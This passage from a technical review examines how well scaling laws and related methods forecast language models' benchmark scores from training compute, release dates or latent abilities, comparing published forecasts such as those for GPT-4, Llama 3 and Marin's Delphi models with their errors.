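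Multiple-choice tests need a correction for guessing, because the law lets a very small model score zero and a guesser does better than that. Krajewski and colleagues rescale the scores first:

corrected score = (score − chance) / (1 − chance)

On a test with four options, chance is 25%. Correcting for chance turns raw scores of 55% and 70% into 40% and 60%. The law then forecasts a corrected score of 75%, which is equivalent to a raw score of 81%. The chance level can differ from one divided by the number of options. The researchers estimated it by averaging the scores of ten tiny models, and found 29% on ARC-Easy and 21.5% on ARC-Challenge instead of 25%. They also excluded from the fit any run that scored less than five points above chance.

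The researchers ran 130 experiments, training models of up to 17 billion parameters on up to 350 billion tokens. The training data was 75% web text, 15% computer code and 10% mathematics. For the main test, they used 20 tokens per parameter, fitted the scaling law to models trained with at most 6 × 10^21 FLOP, and forecast the performance of models trained with up to 6.7 times that much compute.

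They compared their law with a "broken" scaling law, which Caballero and colleagues proposed in 2023. It joins two power laws with a smooth bend, so the rate of improvement can change at some amount of compute. It has six constants to fit when there is one bend, while the direct law has two.

| Test | Subject | Direct law, error | Broken law, error |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ | science | 0.5 | 0.5 |
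| ARC-Challenge | harder school science | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| Winogrande | what a pronoun refers to | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| PIQA | physical know-how | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| LBPP | programming | 1.5 | 0.7 |
| WebQS | factual questions | 1.7 | 0.3 |
| HumanEval | programming | 1.7 | 2.9 |
| ARC-Easy | school science | 1.9 | 5.6 |
| LAMBADA | last word of a passage | 2.6 | 0.4 |
| TriviaQA | general knowledge | 2.6 | 4.2 |
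| HellaSwag | what happens next | 3.0 | 1.7 |
| GSM8K | school mathematics | 5.6 | 8.1 |
| Average | | 2.0 | 2.5 |

Each law was more accurate than the other on six tests, though the broken law was only slightly better on SciQ. The direct law had the smaller average error because its largest errors were smaller than the broken law's. However, some of its errors were small in points but large relative to the score. Scores on LBPP were so low that an error of 1.5 points was 13% of the actual score.

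Extra constants help when the data can determine their values, but here the data often could not. When the researchers fitted the broken law to all their models, the bend fell beyond the largest model on all twelve tests. For GSM8K, the fitted curve eventually levels off at 152%, above the maximum possible score of 100%.

The direct law has a ceiling of 100%, which is too high if some answers in the key are wrong. Adding a constant to the right-hand side gives a lower ceiling. This cut the error from 1.5 to 0.2 points on PIQA and from 3.0 to 0.8 on HellaSwag, with ceilings of 90% and 91%. But it produced a ceiling of 51% on WebQS, which Krajewski and colleagues consider unlikely to be right. The ceiling is hard to estimate from models that are still far below it.

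Averaging the scores before fitting made forecasting easier. The direct law missed the mean of ten of the tests by 1.2 points. This supports the suspicion that averaging partly explains why the error Gadre and colleagues reported was only about one point. A historian forecasting one transcription task would not have that advantage.

When a transcription model's word accuracy is close to 100%, the negative logarithm of that accuracy almost equals the error rate. At 96% accuracy, for example, the negative logarithm is 0.041 and the error rate is 0.04. Under the direct law, errors in this range should therefore fall by a constant proportion each time compute rises by a constant factor. Humphries saw much the same pattern from one Gemini generation to the next. The law could explain his results if Google multiplied its compute by a similar factor each time and changed nothing else. Outsiders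 don't know whether either condition holds, and Krajewski and colleagues did not test models that accept images.

They also fitted a version with separate terms for parameters (N) and tokens (D):

−ln(score) = A/N^α + B/D^β

On held-out models, including some with 160 tokens per parameter, the average error was 1.8 points. Predicting the score from the parameter count alone, as in reading (a), can fail badly within one recipe. With the constants fitted for GSM8K, this version predicts that a model with 1.73 billion parameters will score about 7% after 36 billion tokens and about 18% after 290 billion.

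### Whether to go through the loss

The studies reach different conclusions about which method works better. Krajewski and colleagues tried two versions of the two-stage method on their own models and got average errors of 4.4 and 4.7 points, compared with 1.5 for the direct law. The 1.5 is lower than the 2.0 in the table above, perhaps because this comparison uses a different set of tests. They attribute the two-stage method's larger errors to the way an error in the predicted loss becomes a larger error in the score.

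Chen and colleagues, by contrast, found that their two-stage forecasts were clearly better than direct ones. They argue that compute alone cannot determine a score, because models with equal compute can differ in size, data and learning-rate schedule. When Bhagia and colleagues merged their two stages into a single formula, its predictions were off by more than 30 points on average.

Part of the disagreement comes from the formulas. Chen and colleagues' direct method fitted an ordinary power law to the score, a form that Krajewski and colleagues rejected. Bhagia and colleagues' merged formula has many more constants than the direct law. The available data also differed. On most of their tests, Chen and colleagues had only three finished models that beat chance, so the extra data points from partly trained models helped them a lot. Krajewski and colleagues had dozens of finished models, all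 trained with the same number of tokens per parameter, which removes one of the main objections to using compute alone.

The distances were very different too. The next table compares each target's compute with that of the largest model used for fitting.

| Study | Method | Compute of target / largest fitted model | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gadre and colleagues | two-stage | about 24 | within 1 point, average of 17 tasks |
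| Bhagia and colleagues | two-stage | about 80 and 200 | 3.8 and 4.2 points, mean over 8 tasks |
| Chen and colleagues | two-stage | about 5 and 10 | within 5% and 10%, relative |
| Krajewski and colleagues | direct | up to 6.7 | 2.0 points, mean over 12 tasks |

The direct law has the smallest average error on single tasks, but it was tested on a much shorter extrapolation than the ladder was. These results don't show how accurate it would be at 80 or 200 times the compute.

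A close fit to small models' scores is weak evidence that a curve will predict a larger model's score well. Chen and colleagues' direct curve fitted their small models more closely than the two-stage curve did, but gave worse forecasts. On ARC-Challenge, Krajewski and colleagues instead found that a two-stage curve fitted the small models better than the broken law did, but extrapolated worse.

### Tasks that follow no simple curve

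Gadre and colleagues had picked their 17 tasks from a set of 46, and Lourie and colleagues re-examined the full set. The score followed a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss on only 18 of the 46 tasks, or 39%. On each of the others, the score either fell as the loss improved, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, showed no trend, or was too noisy to classify.

They then compared these results with those of DataDecide, a project that had trained models on some of the same datasets and tested them on ten of the same tasks. Three of the ten gave noticeably different trends:

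- CommonsenseQA scores rose and fell irregularly in the data from Gadre and colleagues but followed a clean curve in DataDecide.
- BoolQ, a test of yes/no questions, showed a trend in the first set and none in DataDecide, whose models covered too narrow a range of loss.
- MMLU scores rose in both, but the shape of the curve and the amount of noise were very different.

Gadre and colleagues used fewer answer options for CommonsenseQA, which may be why its trend differed. The projects also differed in architecture and in how they worded the tasks, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of test format. The exam-format result from Bhagia and colleagues is better evidence about that effect because the models and questions were the same.

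Differences in the choice of tasks and the standard for success explain much of the gap between the 39% success rate and the small errors that Krajewski and colleagues report on all twelve of their tests. Krajewski and colleagues chose well-known tests, dropped scores near chance, kept to one recipe and extrapolated a short way. Lourie and colleagues included many tasks on which small models had barely begun to improve, and they looked for a regular curve over the whole range. The same task can meet one standard and fail the other. If every model scores at chance on a test, Lourie and colleagues would count it as irregular because there is no trend, but a forecast of "no change" for a slightly larger model would probably be accurate.

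The direct law also avoids one source of irregularity, the choice of text for measuring loss, because it does not use loss.

Task selection does not explain everything. CommonsenseQA was one of the 17 tasks that passed the filter of Gadre and colleagues, but its scores in their data still rose and fell. Bhagia and colleagues later used different models and forecast scores on the same test to within 3.5 points. A task can therefore look regular in one laboratory's data and irregular in another's, and nobody has a reliable rule for predicting which. Krajewski and colleagues say that extrapolation becomes reliable only above a level of compute that varies by task, and that tests with a pass mark or a mixture of subtasks may not follow their law.

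Neither set of tasks is a random sample of what people use models for, so the 39% describes 46 benchmarks and isn't the probability that a transcription score will be predictable.

### How training data changes the curve

Krajewski and colleagues repeated their experiment with web text from C4 as the only training data. The models beat chance by more than 10 points on eight tests, and the direct law again fitted those scores well, with new constants. The models scored no better than chance on the code and mathematics tests.

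Two models were trained with the same compute, each with 7 billion parameters and 137 billion training tokens, but on different data. For the model whose data included code and mathematics, the fitted formula gives a GSM8K score of about 38%. The other, trained only on C4, scored at chance, which is about zero on this test. A prediction based on compute alone would have been the same for both. Reading (b) is consistent with this result only because it requires a fixed recipe.

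Data can also change the relation between loss and score. When Lourie and colleagues measured loss on C4 text, models trained on C4 and models trained on RedPajama fell on the same curve for HellaSwag. When they measured loss on computer code, the C4 models scored much higher at the same loss, probably because RedPajama contains code from GitHub. Training on code lowers a model's loss on code without teaching it much about everyday scenes, so a RedPajama model can match a C4 model's code loss and still score lower on HellaSwag.

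Chen and colleagues ran into the same problem when they varied the proportion of code in the training data. More code can lower the loss on code and raise it on general text, so the average stays the same even though the model's abilities change. They therefore predicted a separate loss for each kind of text and used a small neural network to turn those losses into a score. For models with 3 and 7 billion parameters trained on various mixtures, the relative errors were within 10% on most tests.

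This suggests that the effect of data is fairly regular. Krajewski and colleagues cite related work from 2024 in which Brandfonbrener and colleagues predicted the loss on one dataset from the loss on another. But a forecaster has to know the training data, or at least be able to measure the model's loss on several kinds of text. Outsiders rarely know the training data for the commercial models that read handwriting.

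### A neural network in place of a formula

If different tasks follow different curves, a forecaster could learn the patterns from past training runs instead of looking for one formula. Hu and colleagues did this with a neural predictor trained on 144 DataDecide runs, which covered six model sizes and 24 datasets. Its average error was slightly more than half that of the usual S-shaped (logistic) law.

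About 90% of the improvement came from replacing the formula with a network that used only the task's earlier scores. The other 10% came from adding the probabilities on individual tokens. Within a single run, then, a task's earlier scores predicted its later ones better than the average loss did.

The formulas were much less accurate when the training recipe changed. The errors of the logistic and broken laws were about four times as large on Pythia and OLMo-Hybrid, model families outside the training set, as on new runs of the DataDecide models. The network had the lowest error on these families too. It also did well on 13 tasks that Hu and colleagues had withheld from its training. The formulas cannot make predictions for such tasks because they must be fitted to each task separately.

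Their results include a baseline that ignores the model and always predicts the task's average score in the training data, which is a useful check on all the errors in this section. On MMLU the baseline was off by 3.9 points, the logistic law by 3.6 and the broken law by 4.0. The two laws therefore did little or no better than a constant, even though their errors look small. The network's error was 2.0 points. A forecast of transcription errors needs a similar baseline, such as the assumption that the next model will do exactly as well as the last.

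The network also estimates its uncertainty. Its 80% ranges contained the true score 77.6% of the time, so they were only slightly too narrow. Given two runs, it correctly predicted which would finish with the better score on a task 76.6% of the time, compared with 63.7% for the logistic law.

These results show that a single fixed formula fits many tasks poorly, but the network applies to fewer cases than the ladder or the direct law. It needs scores from the start of a run, so it cannot predict a model's performance before training starts, and for a commercial model only the developer has those scores.

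## Forecasts published before the results were known

Researchers who already know a model's score can try several versions of a formula and keep the one that comes closest. Committing to a forecast in advance prevents this. OpenAI and Meta have both described forecasts for their leading models, but each published the forecast together with the result.

### GPT-4's loss and coding scores

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) contains the best-known example. Shortly after GPT-4's training began, OpenAI predicted the model's final loss on the company's own code, which was not in the training data. The researchers fitted a power law with a constant floor to the losses of models trained with the same methods and at most 1/10,000 of GPT-4's compute. They call the prediction highly accurate but give no figure for the error.

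OpenAI also made forecasts for HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, from models with at most 1/1,000 of the compute. It registered these before training finished, using only information from before training began. The forecasts were for this quantity, where the pass rate is the share of attempts that solve a problem and C is training compute:

average of −ln(pass rate) = α / C^k

The similar law that Krajewski and colleagues later proposed takes the logarithm of the whole test score, while OpenAI took the logarithm of the pass rate on each problem and then averaged. Suppose a model solves one problem in 90% of attempts and another in 10%. Its average pass rate is 50%. The negative logarithms are 0.105 and 2.303, which average 1.204. A model that solves each problem in 30% of attempts has the same average logarithm, so an accurate forecast of that average doesn't determine the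 ordinary score. GPT-4 scored 67.0% on the full test, and the report gives no forecast of that number.

OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems because very low pass rates are difficult or impossible to estimate. It sorted the other 149 into six groups by how well smaller models did on them. The report shows the result for only one group, the third easiest, where the forecast was very accurate. OpenAI says the other forecasts were almost as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group. This is surprising because pass rates on easy problems are the simplest to measure in small models.

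OpenAI's example of an ability that remains hard to predict is hindsight neglect, a task from the inverse scaling contest. It asks whether a past bet was worth taking, which depends on the odds and not on how the bet turned out. Suppose someone had a 90% chance of losing $100 and a 10% chance of winning $10, and happened to win. Such a bet loses $89 on average, so the right answer is no. In the prompt's worked examples, good bets always win and bad bets always lose, which makes it easy for a model to learn to judge bets by their outcomes. Larger models had done worse on this task than smaller ones, but GPT-4 reversed the trend, so extending the earlier scores would have wrongly predicted a further decline.

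### Llama 3 on ARC-Challenge

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes Meta's forecast of how its largest Llama 3 model, with 405 billion parameters, would score on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. Meta used the two-stage method, with the loss on the correct answers as the intermediate step.

For the first stage, Meta trained models of 40 million to 16 billion parameters, using between 6 × 10^18 and 10^22 FLOP for each. The 405-billion-parameter model used 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, 3,800 times as much as the largest of these runs. Meta calls this an extrapolation over four orders of magnitude, though 3,800 is closer to three and a half. Meta says the forecast "only slightly underestimates" the final score but doesn't give the error in points.

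The second stage required much less extrapolation than the first, because Meta added its older Llama 2 models to the fit. The largest of them has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 2 trillion tokens, or about 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP, so the new model used only about 45 times as much compute. But Llama 2 had a different data mixture and tokenizer, so the fit relies on the relation between answer loss and score being the same for both training recipes.

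The older models may have helped a great deal. Bhagia and colleagues used a two-stage method on ARC-Challenge with only their own small models, and their forecasts were 10 to 11 points too low even though they extrapolated much less far. ARC-Challenge was also nearly solved by then. GPT-4 had scored 96.3% on it in 2023, so a guess that Meta's new flagship would do about as well was unlikely to be far off. A test on which the best models scored 50% would have challenged the method more.

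### Grouping questions by difficulty

A benchmark score combines easy questions that small models already answer correctly with hard ones that they never do. Xu, Chen and colleagues at ByteDance (2025) tried to separate the two kinds in *Unveiling Downstream Performance Scaling of LLMs*. They trained eight models with 122 million to 12 billion parameters and used them to forecast the scores of a 70-billion-parameter model with the same architecture and data mixture. Based on the published token counts, the 70-billion-parameter model used about 27 times as much compute as the largest of the eight.

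Each small model answered every question 100 times. The researchers then grouped questions whose pass rates rose in a similar way from one model size to the next, and fitted a curve to each group:

score = g + (1 − g) × e^(−a/C^b − c)

Here g is the score from guessing, c sets a ceiling below 100%, and a and b control how fast the score rises with compute. The researchers kept only groups whose curves rose clearly and had a reasonably high ceiling. These groups contained 94% of the questions in MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, but only 53% of those in BBH, a collection of reasoning tasks. The researchers forecast the score on the questions they kept, then converted it to a score for the whole test using a smooth curve based on the small models and on one outside model, Alibaba's Qwen2-72B.

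The table gives the errors in percentage points. The last column is a simple baseline calculated from the published scores. It shows the error from assuming that the new model would score the same as Qwen2-72B.

| Test | Subject | Actual score | Full method | Without Qwen2-72B | Copying Qwen2-72B's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | school mathematics | 88.6 | 2.7 | 3.1 | 0.1 |
| MATH | competition mathematics | 48.0 | 0.8 | 4.0 | 5.1 |
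| BBH | reasoning | 81.7 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| TriviaQA | general knowledge | 80.7 | 2.0 | 2.4 | 3.6 |
| MBPP | programming | 68.0 | 2.4 | 1.6 | 3.6 |
| AGIEval | exams | 58.2 | 1.6 | 5.0 | 6.0 |
| DROP | reading | 76.8 | 1.1 | 2.9 | 0.7 |
| MMLU-Pro | harder exam questions | 57.3 | 1.4 | 1.3 | 0.4 |
| Average | | | 1.6 | 2.6 | 2.6 |

The full method's largest error across eight different tests was only 2.7 points. Without the outside model, though, it was on average no more accurate than copying Qwen2-72B's scores. Copying also beat all four rival methods that Xu and colleagues tried, which had average errors of 3.1 to 5.3 points. But copying relies on knowing that Qwen2-72B is a fair match for the new model, which a forecaster can't always know.

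Xu and colleagues kept the 70-billion-parameter model's scores out of the fit, but they do not say that they recorded a forecast before seeing them. The error also depended on the algorithm used to group the questions, averaging between 2.5 and 3.4 points with the other algorithms. A forecaster would have had to choose an algorithm without knowing which would be most accurate.

### A forecast from release dates

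One set of forecasts from 2025 used release dates instead of compute. The forecasters predicted future models' Elo ratings, which are calculated from head-to-head comparisons of models' answers, then converted the ratings into benchmark scores. They had tested their methods on 38 existing models.

SWE-bench Verified asks AI agents to fix real software bugs. The forecast for the beginning of 2026 was 87% for the best agents and 54% for general-purpose agents with little effort spent on improving their performance. Anthropic reported 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, about six percentage points below the forecast for the best agents, even though the forecasters had warned that they might be too conservative because their method did not account for recent gains from letting models compute for longer. Testing the lower forecast fairly would require a result from an equally simple setup.

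This approach needs no information about a model's size, so even a perfect result would support only reading (c), regular gains between generations.

### Marin's registered forecasts

Marin, an open research project, has gone further than the companies by registering forecasts of loss in advance. Marin's *About Delphi* describes a series of models trained with the same recipe, each using between 3 × 10^18 and 10^23 FLOP. The largest has 25 billion parameters, and Marin forecast its final loss to within 0.2% using 1/300 of the compute needed to train it.

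In May 2026, the Stanford computer scientist Percy Liang reported on another run of 10^23 FLOP, this time for a mixture-of-experts model with 129 billion parameters, 16 billion of them active on each token. The team had preregistered a loss of 2.252 (Liang, 2026, *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run*). The actual loss was lower, so the model did better than predicted, but the difference still counts as a forecasting error.

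Marin also forecast Delphi's scores on MMLU, HumanEval and GSM8K. Delphi models trained with less than about 10^21 FLOP score near chance on these tests, so Marin, like Meta, used models from outside the series to convert loss into a score. Marin's description of Delphi does not include these forecasts' errors.

Later work on the same models shows that an accurate loss forecast does not guarantee an accurate forecast of task scores. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) fitted a standard S-shaped curve to the smaller models' GSM8K scores. Marin had predicted the largest model's loss almost exactly, but the curve predicted only about half of that model's GSM8K score of 25.9%. The prediction was 12 points too low even when the fit included models with a tenth of the largest model's compute.

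To get a usable trend from models that score near zero, van Adrichem and colleagues made the questions gradually easier. In one version, they combined the tested model's next-token predictions with those of a stronger model that had seen the solution. Giving the stronger model more weight made the task easier, and even the weakest models began to score. The researchers fitted one formula relating score to compute and the amount of help, then used it to predict the score with no help. When they fitted it to models with at most 1/1,000 of the largest model's compute, the prediction was within three points of the actual score.

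This test was retrospective, since the large model already existed. With up to three training runs at each level of compute, forecasts from nine different sets of small models were off by 3.3 points on average. With only one run at each level, the average error was 10.2 points.

The same study tested forecasts from parameter count within a model family. It used Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models and AIME, a hard mathematics competition. A standard curve fitted to the scores of the two smallest models predicted that the 32-billion-parameter model would score near 100%, but it scored 12%. The method with hints, using the same two models, was off by three points. Parameter count can therefore help predict scores within a family, but the ordinary scores of very small models may not be enough to base a forecast on.

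### What the accurate forecasts have in common

The next table compares how far each forecast reached and when the forecasters made it.

| Target | Quantity forecast | Target's compute / largest fitted model | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | loss on code | at least 10,000 | shortly after training began |
| GPT-4 | log pass rate on groups of coding problems | at least 1,000 | before training finished |
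| Llama 3 405B | ARC-Challenge score | 3,800 (about 45 in the second stage) | not stated |
| ByteDance's 70-billion-parameter model | eight test scores | 27 | not stated |
| Delphi, 25 billion parameters | loss | 300 | registered in advance |
| Delphi, 25 billion parameters, with hints | GSM8K score | 1,000 | after the result |

All these forecasters had small models built and trained in mostly the same way as the target model. When Xu and colleagues applied their question groups to a mixture-of-experts model instead, the average error doubled to 3.1 points and the largest was 8.1. They also forecast the 70-billion-parameter model's scores after a final stage of training on higher-quality data. Although the small models had gone through the same stage, the forecast for TriviaQA was 79.3%, slightly below the large model's score before that stage. The score rose to 84.1%.

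Meta found that adding GSM8K's training questions to the end of training raised the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model's score on separate GSM8K questions by 24%, but made a negligible difference to the 405-billion-parameter model. A curve fitted to small models trained this way could badly overestimate how much the added questions would help the largest one.

Most of the forecasts are for base models, but post-training can shift scores substantially without changing pretraining compute (*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, 2026). The effect varies by task. For example, OpenAI found that GPT-4's base and post-trained versions did equally well on average on multiple-choice exam questions.

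The choice of tasks also makes successful forecasts more likely. OpenAI excluded the hardest coding problems, and Xu and colleagues excluded multiple-choice tests scored by comparing the probabilities of the options, because those tests violate the assumptions behind their formula. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) notes that earlier methods had not been tested on reasoning tasks such as graduate-level science and olympiad programming.

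OpenAI and Meta both succeeded despite extrapolating more than a thousandfold, but OpenAI forecast an unusual quantity on selected problems, and Meta had the older Llama 2 models to shorten the extrapolation in its second stage. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) tested the effect of distance directly by forecasting the pass rates of the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model from progressively smaller ones. The forecasts were useful when the fit included models within a factor of about 100 of the target's compute. With only smaller models, the errors grew and the fitted constants became unreliable.

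### Unpublished forecasts

Nobody outside the companies knows how many forecasts they made and never published. A developer that forecasts 20 scores can publish only the most accurate forecast, so a single accurate result is weak evidence for a method. The four rival methods that Xu and colleagues tested would all look reliable if each were judged only by its best test. Each was within 1.5 points on at least one of the eight tests, but each also missed another by 6 points or more, and the largest error was 13 points.

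Meta shows its forecast for one benchmark, and OpenAI shows results for one of its six groups of problems. These omissions don't mean either company hid a failure, and OpenAI disclosed that its forecast missed on the easiest group. Companies have a reason to withhold even successful forecasts, because a fitted curve can reveal how much compute they used. OpenAI's charts give compute only as a fraction of GPT-4's.

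Most of the evidence of failure comes from researchers who had no flagship model to promote, such as Lourie and colleagues, who found a regular trend on only 39% of tasks. The successes that developers publish are therefore probably more accurate than a typical forecast. In the GPT-4 report, OpenAI said it planned to register predictions for various capabilities before training large models, and hoped this would become a common goal. Such a register would need to include every forecast so that outsiders could count both the failures and the successes.

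## Comparing models from many developers

A developer can train small models to forecast a large one, but outsiders usually have only published models, which have different recipes. Fitting one curve to all of them therefore tests a stronger claim than reading (b), under which training compute predicts the score when the recipe is fixed. If one curve fit them all, an outsider could estimate a new model's score from its compute without knowing how its developer trained it.

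### One curve for every recipe

Owen (2024) fitted curves relating benchmark scores to compute across public models from different families. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) point out in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* that this approach is risky because some families may perform better than others with the same compute.

The approach also works better for some tasks than others. In *Not-Just-Scaling Laws*, Liu, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) fitted a separate formula to each of 12 benchmarks, using the parameter and token counts of 92 open base models. Scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, seemed to follow a U-shaped curve as scale increased. Scores on HumanEval, a programming benchmark, had more outliers. Such differences affect forecasts for a single task, even though an average over many tests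 can hide them.

Liu and colleagues then added details of each model's recipe, such as its architecture and the share of computer code in its training data. Few developers release their data, so the researchers also had each model write 5,000 to 10,000 texts and sorted them into types, such as web pages, books and code, for clues about what it had learned from. Compared with using parameters and tokens alone, the extra information improved predictions on every benchmark, by between 3% and 28%.

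### A few abilities behind many scores

Ruan and colleagues found a way to pool data from different model families while allowing for their different efficiencies. They began with the scores of 77 base models from 21 families on eight benchmarks that cover general knowledge, common sense, mathematics, programming, truthfulness and several languages. A model that does well on one benchmark tends to do well on the others, so the eight scores are largely redundant.

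A standard technique called principal component analysis can summarize such a table of scores. It finds the weighted combination of scores that captures the most variation among models, then the one that captures the most of what is left, and so on. The first combination, which Ruan and colleagues call general capability, was roughly an average of all eight scores and accounted for nearly 80% of the variation. Two more combinations, one emphasizing mathematics and code and the other mainly programming, raised the total to about 97%.

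The next step was to relate these abilities to compute. Within each family, general capability rose in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of training compute, but different families had different lines. Ruan and colleagues therefore used two relations:

ability = a × log(compute) + b

log-odds of success on a task = w × ability + c

The constants a and b are specific to each family and describe how efficiently it turns compute into ability, while w and c are specific to each task and are the same for every family. When there are several abilities, each has its own weight. Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the probability of success divided by the probability of failure, so a score of 50% has log-odds of 0 and 73% has log-odds of about 1.

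Suppose family A's ability is log10(compute) − 22 and family B's is log10(compute) − 21.5, and that the log-odds of success on some task are 2 × ability − 2.

| Model | Compute (FLOP) | Ability | Log-odds | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Family A, smaller | 10^23 | 1.0 | 0 | 50% |
| Family A, larger | 10^23.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 73% |
| Family B | 10^23 | 1.5 | 1 | 73% |

Two of these models have equal compute but scores 23 points apart, so no single curve based on compute can fit both. A curve based on ability fits all three. Family A needs about 3.2 times as much compute as family B to reach the same score.

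To test the method, Ruan and colleagues fitted it to 47 models trained with no more compute than the smallest Llama 2 model (8.4 × 10^22 FLOP), then predicted the scores of 30 larger ones. The tasks included some that Wei and colleagues had called emergent, such as unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian. The abilities predicted these scores much better than compute did. The method also predicted GPT-4's results on two collections of agent tasks from weaker models' results, even though OpenAI had not disclosed GPT-4's compute.

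That last result also shows the method's main limitation for predicting performance from scale. To predict GPT-4's score, Ruan and colleagues calculated its ability from its scores on other tests. A forecast that starts from compute also needs constants for the model family, which come from models whose scores are already known.

### How the method did on later models

In May 2024 Ruan and colleagues registered their fitted curves, and that September they checked them against 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1 405B. The curves predicted these models' performance accurately. This is good evidence that scores on different tests continued to rise together, but the predictions again used the new models' benchmark scores rather than their size.

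Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, who forecast SWE-bench Verified scores from release dates, also compared compute with other predictors on 38 models and six newer benchmarks in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025). They repeatedly fitted curves to earlier models and tested those curves on later ones. Following Owen, they adjusted for models trained on unusually many tokens by replacing each model's compute with the least compute that would give the same loss under the 2022 formula.

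Predictions from general capability, calculated without the benchmark being predicted, had a typical error of 6.8 percentage points, compared with 8.0 for Elo ratings, 10.2 for compute and 14.6 for release date. These are root-mean-square errors, which give large misses extra weight. Ruan's idea still worked on newer models and harder tests, and compute again predicted performance less accurately than other scores did.

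The order changed when Pimpale and colleagues forecast only the leading models, starting from something known in advance. The table shows the errors in percentage points, with and without an intermediate step.

| Intermediate step | Starting from compute | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Elo rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| General capability | 10.5 | 8.2 |

A model's release date predicted its scores better than compute did, with either intermediate step. Pimpale and colleagues suggest that the date reflects both growing compute and improving recipes. This favors reading (c), on which each generation brings a regular gain. However, each test included few leading models, so these errors are less certain than those for all 38 models.

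Other researchers have since built on the same idea. *Sloth* (2024) predicts a few shared skills from parameters and training tokens, allowing model families to differ in how efficiently they turn these into skill. It reports accurate predictions on 12 benchmarks and needs fewer models per family than fitting a separate scaling law to each family would. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) also found that a small number of skills could explain a wide range of scores. It lets families differ in their level of ability, but not in how steeply they improve with scale, which it leaves to future work.

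Compute may not drive all of these abilities. In the data for *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, three components explained about 95% of the variation, but only the leading one clearly rose with compute. Performance on a task that depends heavily on the other two would be hard to forecast from compute, even if other test scores predicted it well.

Reading handwriting may be such a task. The benchmarks in these studies use text, so they can't show how closely a model's ability to read old documents follows its general capability. In Humphries's tests, the character errors of Gemini 3 Pro and OpenAI's model differed tenfold, which suggests that transcription also depends on something more specific.

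### How much of a score compute explains

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to separate the effect of compute from the effects of better recipes. They collected 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, with scores on the MMLU-Pro exam questions. After correcting the scores for guessing, they fitted this formula:

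log-odds of score = constant + 0.79 × log10(compute) + period + developer + model

The period term captures progress shared by the whole field across three release periods. The developer term captures how much better or worse a company's models do than expected from their compute and release period. The model term is whatever remains.

Ten times the compute raises log10(compute) by 1, which adds 0.79 to the log-odds. A score of 40% has log-odds of ln(0.4/0.6), or −0.41. Adding 0.79 gives 0.38, which corresponds to a score of about 60%.

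Models from the same developer could differ by more than that. After allowing for compute and release period, Mertens and colleagues found that models at the 90th percentile of efficiency used compute 41 times as effectively as those at the 10th. The base-10 logarithm of 41 is 1.61, which multiplied by 0.79 gives 1.27. Adding this to −0.41 gives 0.86, so two models with the same compute could score about 40% and 70%.

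The next table applies the same calculation to other starting scores.

| Starting score | With ten times the compute | With 41 times the efficiency, same compute |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 28% |
| 40% | 60% | 70% |
| 80% | 90% | 93% |
| 95% | 97.7% | 98.5% |

In the last row, ten times the compute cuts the error rate from 5% to 2.3%. This 54% reduction is within the 50–70% that Humphries reported for each generation of transcription models. But a more efficient recipe cuts errors by about 70% with no extra compute, so a gain of this size could come from either more compute or a better recipe. The comparison is only illustrative, because the best model in the study scored 84.6%, below the 95% accuracy at which this row starts, and none of the scores measured transcription.

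Compute explained 32% of the variation in log-odds across all 809 models and 45% among the 122 models from ten major developers. The regression left 47% of the variation unexplained in the full sample, compared with 36% among the major developers.

The 32% is low partly because many models in the sample have the same recorded compute but different scores, and compute cannot explain those differences. Of the 809 models, 770 came from a public leaderboard, and these were built on only 211 base models. Where a developer gave no separate figure for a fine-tuned model, Mertens and colleagues used the token count of its base model.

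Mertens and colleagues also say that compute explains 80–90% of performance at the frontier, meaning among the highest-scoring models. This figure measures something different. They added up the terms of the formula for a single model and calculated compute's share of the total. The share was 77% for Meta's Llama 2 70B, the best model from the start of the study, and 88% for OpenAI's GPT-4.5, the best from the end.

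Both findings can be true. If two models used the same amount of compute, it explains none of the difference between them, even though it may account for most of what each can do. Compute matters most when the amounts are far apart, and Mertens and colleagues estimate that GPT-4.5 used about 5,000 times as much as Llama 2 70B. The table breaks down the difference between Llama 2 70B's score of 30.2% and GPT-4.5's score of 84.6%.

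| Source of the change | Log-odds |
|---|---|
| Compute | +2.9 |
| Progress shared by the field | +0.7 |
| Developer | +0.3 |
| Individual model | −1.3 |
| Total (from unrounded figures) | +2.5 |

Compute alone contributes more than the whole increase, but the model term is known only after the test. A forecaster who started from Llama 2 70B's score and used the other three terms would have predicted about 96% for GPT-4.5, 11 points too high. Using compute alone would have given 89%, which is closer only because leaving out the other gains offset part of the error. Compute can therefore account for a large share of the increase at the frontier without giving an accurate forecast there.

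The 0.79 is an average across models with different amounts of compute. Among the 61 major-developer models with the most compute, ten times the compute added 0.47 to the log-odds, which would move a score of 40% to about 52%. Among the 61 with the least, it added 1.10, which would move the same score to 67%. Using the slope for the models with the most compute, the rise in compute from Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5 would contribute about 1.7 of the 2.5 log-odds, or roughly two thirds.

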